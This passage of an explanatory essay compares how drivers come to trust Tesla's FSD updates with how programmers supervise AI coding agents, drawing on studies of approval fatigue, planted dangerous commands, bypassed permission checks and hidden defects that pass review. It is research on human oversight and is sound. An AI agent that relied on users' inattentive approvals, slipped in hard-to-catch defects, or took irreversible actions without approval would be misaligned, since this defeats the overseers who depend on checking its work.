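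Evidence on how drivers respond to real updates is thin. The interviews and survey rely on what Tesla enthusiasts said, and the Iowa experiments used a simulator and simpler systems than FSD. None of them recorded where owners looked or how often they took over on real roads before and after an update. The month-long trial of borrowed Teslas recorded behaviour there, but did not examine the effect of updates.

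### Whether a better version justifies more reliance

If a new version is much better, a driver who trusts it no more than the old one is undertrusting it. Reynolds mentions an owner who covered more than 11,000 miles on FSD without touching the steering wheel or pedals. That owner would have little reason to expect the mistakes the software made in 2021.

The likely size of the improvement also matters. In Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent*, the site's editor estimates that version 14 goes a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions. Suppose its drivers miss one in 100 of the mistakes that require them to intervene, so that one goes uncaught about every 200,000 miles. If version 15 really makes such mistakes 25 times less often, its drivers would have to miss more than one in four before uncaught mistakes became more common. If version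 14 drivers miss more than one in 25, version 15 would have fewer uncaught mistakes even if its drivers caught none.

This is a strong argument for using the better version but a weaker one for watching it less, because a driver who keeps watching gets the new software's benefits and can still catch some of its remaining mistakes. The argument also assumes that those mistakes are no more severe or harder to catch than the old ones, and that Tesla's figure is right. If Tesla calculated the figure from how often customers stepped in, the rate could have fallen partly because drivers were watching less. Tesla hasn't published enough about its method to rule this out.

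The editor has tested every version of Autopilot and FSD, and has corrected their mistakes more times than he can count. With version 14 he often travelled hundreds of miles without intervening, and after a few weeks of daily use he noticed himself becoming complacent, even though he knew FSD's history. This is one person's account, but it is useful because he can compare his own behaviour across versions.

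Drivers who intervene less often also get less practice. A driver who covers 1,000 miles a month on FSD would need to make a critical intervention about once every two months at version 14's estimated rate, and about once every four years at version 15's. If Tesla kept releasing updates every two weeks, it would release about a hundred versions in those four years. The driver would have almost no experience of how the current version fails.

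Version 15 may also have loosened the safeguards. According to 座舱笔记, it monitors drivers less strictly at high speed, though the camera now works better when drivers wear hats or sunglasses.

### Ways to help drivers relearn the car

A carmaker could reset the car to cautious settings after a major update, with a longer following distance and a lower maximum speed, and let the owner change them back. This would make the driver notice that something was different. If it happened every two weeks, though, it would annoy people, and they would soon learn to restore their old settings without thinking. The reset settings would also need to be more cautious than Autopilot's default following distance, which was short enough to frighten one of the interviewed drivers.

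A short relearning period after an update would help more. For the first 200 miles, say, the car could alert inattentive drivers sooner and ask them to confirm each lane change. Drivers would be more likely to notice if the system had become worse on their usual route before they relaxed. They would still learn little about rare failures, which seldom occur in so few miles.

Either measure requires the carmaker to decide which updates are large enough to justify it. *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how much an update changes a system. The method represents the system as a network of connected components, including the driver, and compares the connections before and after the update. The paper applies it to two versions of ACC as an example. A larger change would suggest that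 drivers need more education.

The method seems well suited to an update that adds a feature or gives the driver a new task. It may miss important changes in a system like FSD, where engineers can retrain a neural network without adding or removing any components. The diagram would look the same even if the car had started to take curves differently. For such updates, a carmaker could run the old and new software on recorded drives and look for places where they would act differently.

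That comparison could also make notices more useful. When the commuter next approaches the bridge where she always takes over, she could get a message that the car now responds differently to shadows on the road, instead of a long list of improvements. She could then test the change with her foot near the accelerator. The notice should describe what may have become worse as well as what has improved. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker thought that Tesla's blunt email to FSD Beta users had encouraged appropriate use at first, but they did not know how long the effect would last.

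The timing of such education is still an open question. According to *Toyota Consumer Education*, the Iowa team's next study will bring people back to the simulator several times and give them information at different points. This should help show whether drivers learn more from information given before they use a new feature or after they have had some trouble with it.

Researchers also need to record the software version for every trip. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of an update in a driver's third month for the effect of three months' experience. Carmakers would need to tell them what each version changed, since release notes can be incomplete. Researchers could then compare owners who received an update early with owners of the same model still waiting for it. The comparison would be most convincing if the carmaker chose the early group at random, since people who volunteer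 for new software probably trust it more to begin with.

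## What driver experience suggests about trust in AI agents

Suppose the commuter with the Mach-E is a programmer. At work, she uses an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as produce text, to fix a fault in her company's billing software. The agent reads files, runs commands and rewrites code. It sometimes pauses for her approval, and at the end she decides whether to accept the result. As on her drive to work, she is supervising a machine that usually does its job well.

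Several writers have seen a resemblance between supervising partly automated cars and supervising other AI. Krikorian used his Tesla crash to raise wider concerns about AI. Dan Davies, quoted in the comments on *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*, discussed the idea that AI could replace most managers and leave the rest to check its output. He thought the remaining managers would struggle to keep paying attention, as people do when they monitor self-driving cars. He added that a manager who checked too quickly might not discover the mistake for a long time.

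In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. They think agents make this worse, because users must pursue their own goals while checking a fast stream of actions and answering repeated requests for approval. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. Usage records and experiments can test their predictions about how people who supervise agents behave.

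### How supervision changes with experience

The largest set of records comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different numbers of sessions, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt it during a turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

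| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

In driving terms, experienced users relied on the system more but also took over more often. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the change looks more like learning than complacency.

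The shift to automatic approval probably does not explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate with automatic approval and another without it, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with it and only 1% without it. That difference seems too large. Experienced users may also watch more actively or, as Anthropic notes, give the agent harder tasks. Interrupting does not always mean catching a mistake. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

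The comparison has the same weakness as surveys of long-term car owners, because people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before becoming experienced. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day, so these were very heavy users. Some may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the default.

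Agent users can gain experience much faster than drivers. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, far more than drivers in the Volvo trial averaged with Pilot Assist in a month. If familiarity depends on hours of use, agent users could become complacent within days.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from almost 18,000 sessions that developers chose to log publicly. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the code kept by developers rose from under 20% to over 50%. Yet users still interrupted about 4.5% of Claude Code's turns. They also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

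A driver who had to correct the car this often would have little chance to become complacent. But these figures cover the whole group over time, so new users could hide changes in individuals. Developers who publish their sessions may also be more careful than most.

### When approval becomes routine

Developers may correct the work they see and still pay little attention to permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this inattention "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

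The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

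This drop fits the complacency view, but most testers missed the command even early on, so a long run of safe requests cannot have been the main cause of their inattention. The drop also happened within one session, so tiredness could explain it, and it is weak evidence about months of use. Anthropic did not report whether it chose the timing at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The testers also had little at stake, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was using the experiment to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

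Drivers learned to satisfy attention reminders by nudging the wheel, and clicking "approve" on an AI agent's request takes even less effort. Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided prompts by either bypassing permission checks or telling the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system.

Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 203 developers described how they supervised coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code may not reveal the damage.

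Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably does not cause carelessness, since developers who give agents more freedom may run into more problems. But the result resembles the interviews with Tesla drivers who knew they had to supervise Autopilot and misused it anyway.

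In the same survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%. This suggests that people tend to supervise agents in similar ways across activities. However, most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may reflect individuals adjusting to the task.

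Default settings also affect how often users let an agent act without asking them. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, software checks each action and the user sees far fewer prompts. A later rise in automatic approval would therefore not show that users had come to trust the agent more, just as driving hands-free in a car designed for it does not prove greater trust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

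Users may also lose track of what they have allowed. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) connects coding agents to research on mode awareness, or knowing which mode an automated system is in. An agent can read a request, choose an operation and run it while the user sees only one reply. The user may think the agent is still planning when it has already changed a file, much as a BlueCruise driver may miss a switch between hands-on and hands-free modes.

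### Studies that follow the same people

Few studies have measured the same developers' trust repeatedly. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) did so with students who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. It measured their trust after one hour and after ten days, and found that average trust increased. Students said that seeing correct suggestions and learning how Copilot used their existing code raised their trust, while seeing wrong suggestions lowered it. Ten days may be too short to reveal rare or slow-developing problems.

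Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time people spent on different tasks, but did not measure trust on a scale. Time shifted from creating software towards checking it. For time spent on code review, 40% gave a higher rating in April than in October, and 23% gave a lower one.

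Some participants described checking the tools' output less over time, and others described checking it more. One said that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking", while another was spending more time checking that code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. The share of respondents whose main concern was maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) rose from 3% to 19%. This fits the learning view, since code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for months.

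But 82% of the matched participants had changed their combination of tools between the two questionnaires, so they may have been responding to new software as well as gaining experience. Many were also using assistants that suggest code rather than agents that carry out whole tasks. Studies of drivers have a similar problem when an update changes the car, but drivers seldom change carmakers within six months.

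*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a single survey, provides broader but less direct evidence. It found that people who used AI and agents more tended to trust them more, and were more likely to say they often trusted the tools over themselves. They were about as worried as lighter users about relying on AI too much. Trust may grow with use, or people who already trust agents may use them more.

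### What people do after a failure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's failures affect programmers' later checking of its code. In a laboratory, 36 programmers each used an agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed the supplied checks on another, and passed them on the third despite a hidden defect, such as ignoring refunds in a billing task.

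Participants fixed half of the hidden defects (12 of 24) when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people careful only briefly, which fits the standard account of trust recovery. The evidence is weak, because the 11 cases came from six people and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

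Feedback may have had a more useful effect. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They seemed to choose better checks and interpret the results more accurately, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and at least one participant had begun to suspect a trap.

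Programming skill was associated with catching defects, but experience with agents was not. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so these figures are imprecise. Still, the results suggest that people don't learn to supervise an agent just by using it a lot. If heavy use also erodes programming skill, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, experienced users could become worse supervisors even if they remained suspicious of the agent.

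### Differences from driving

A driver may have only seconds to prevent a crash, but a programmer can often wait hours before accepting an agent's work. If the agent writes code on a separate copy of the software, the programmer can safely look away while it works, provided she checks the result before anyone uses it. Inattention during the work is therefore a poor measure of complacency. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, eye movements did not reliably predict who would catch a hidden defect. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

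Many mistakes are also reversible. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can restore one if an agent breaks something. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones. Approving these actions is the part of supervising an agent that is most like driving, because a later review can't undo them.

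Agents can also ask for help before they make a mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking in only about 3% of turns. Either way, users cannot assume an agent will ask whenever it needs help.

An agent's failures can stay hidden longer than a car's, which makes agents harder to supervise in this respect. A driver usually finds out within seconds whether the car has stopped in time, but an agent's billing error may go unnoticed for months. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced agent users in which the most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

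A clean record is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a car. If the commuter accepts 300 pieces of work, would notice every failure, and sees none, she can rule out a failure rate above about one in 100 with 95% confidence. If she would notice only 28% of failures, as participants did with hidden defects in the first round, she can rule out only rates above about one in 28. She may feel equally confident in both cases, because her experience is the same. In the experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a hidden defect in place.

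An agent's tasks also vary more than a commute. A commuter can learn that her car brakes at a particular bridge, but an agent's user may never see it handle the same billing problem twice. Success at one task may give the user too much confidence in the agent at another. Feng suggests this could happen in cars with conversational agents, where good route advice might make drivers trust the car's driving more. Feng also warns that a plausible explanation can raise people's confidence in a system that has not become more competent. An agent that describes its work fluently could have the same effect.

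Programmers, however, can test an agent's work in ways that drivers cannot test a car on the road. The commuter could run the billing software on invented customers, including one who gets a refund. She could also thoroughly check a random sample of the work she has accepted to estimate how many faults her quicker reviews miss. Automated tests don't become less thorough with repetition, but they catch only the problems they cover. Work in law or finance may be much harder to test, so findings from programming may not apply there.

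### Which driving findings carry over

| Finding from driving | Support from agent users | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance grows with use | Some: automatic approval is more common among experienced users, and students' trust rose over ten days | The same users' settings and trust ratings over a year, including people who stop |
| Repeated prompts become routine | Some: testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Planted requests at random times over several months |
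| Knowing the risks does not guarantee care | Some: developers aware of incidents reported less careful approval | A trial that informs a random half of users about incidents |
| Failures cause only brief caution | Suggestive: one experiment with very small groups | Checking before and after real failures, on similar and different tasks |
| People learn where the system is weak | Suggestive: concern about maintainability rose over six months | Whether each person's checks become better aimed at the agent's actual mistakes |
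| Safeguards shape behaviour more than trust does | Suggestive: people often bypass prompts, and defaults affect what they approve | Random assignment to different defaults, with trust measured in both groups |

The evidence for growing reliance does not establish growing overtrust. An experienced user who approves more actions may have learned which ones are safe, or may be using a better agent. To distinguish these explanations from overtrust, researchers need to know how often the user approved actions, how often the agent was wrong, and whether the user caught the errors. As with cars, they also need the software version and settings for each session.

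Companies already have some of the necessary records. In a pilot programme, Anthropic (2026) let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only grouped results, to protect privacy. Those results can show what people use AI for, but a study of changing trust would need to link each person's sessions over time. Another Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to track how individuals change.

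Researchers could also run experiments on agent users that would be too dangerous to run on drivers. With users' consent, a company could occasionally plant a harmless mistake in the work an agent does for them, record whether they caught it, and reveal it before they used the result. Planting mistakes at random times over a year would show whether people become less watchful, and whether telling them what they missed makes them better at catching the next one.
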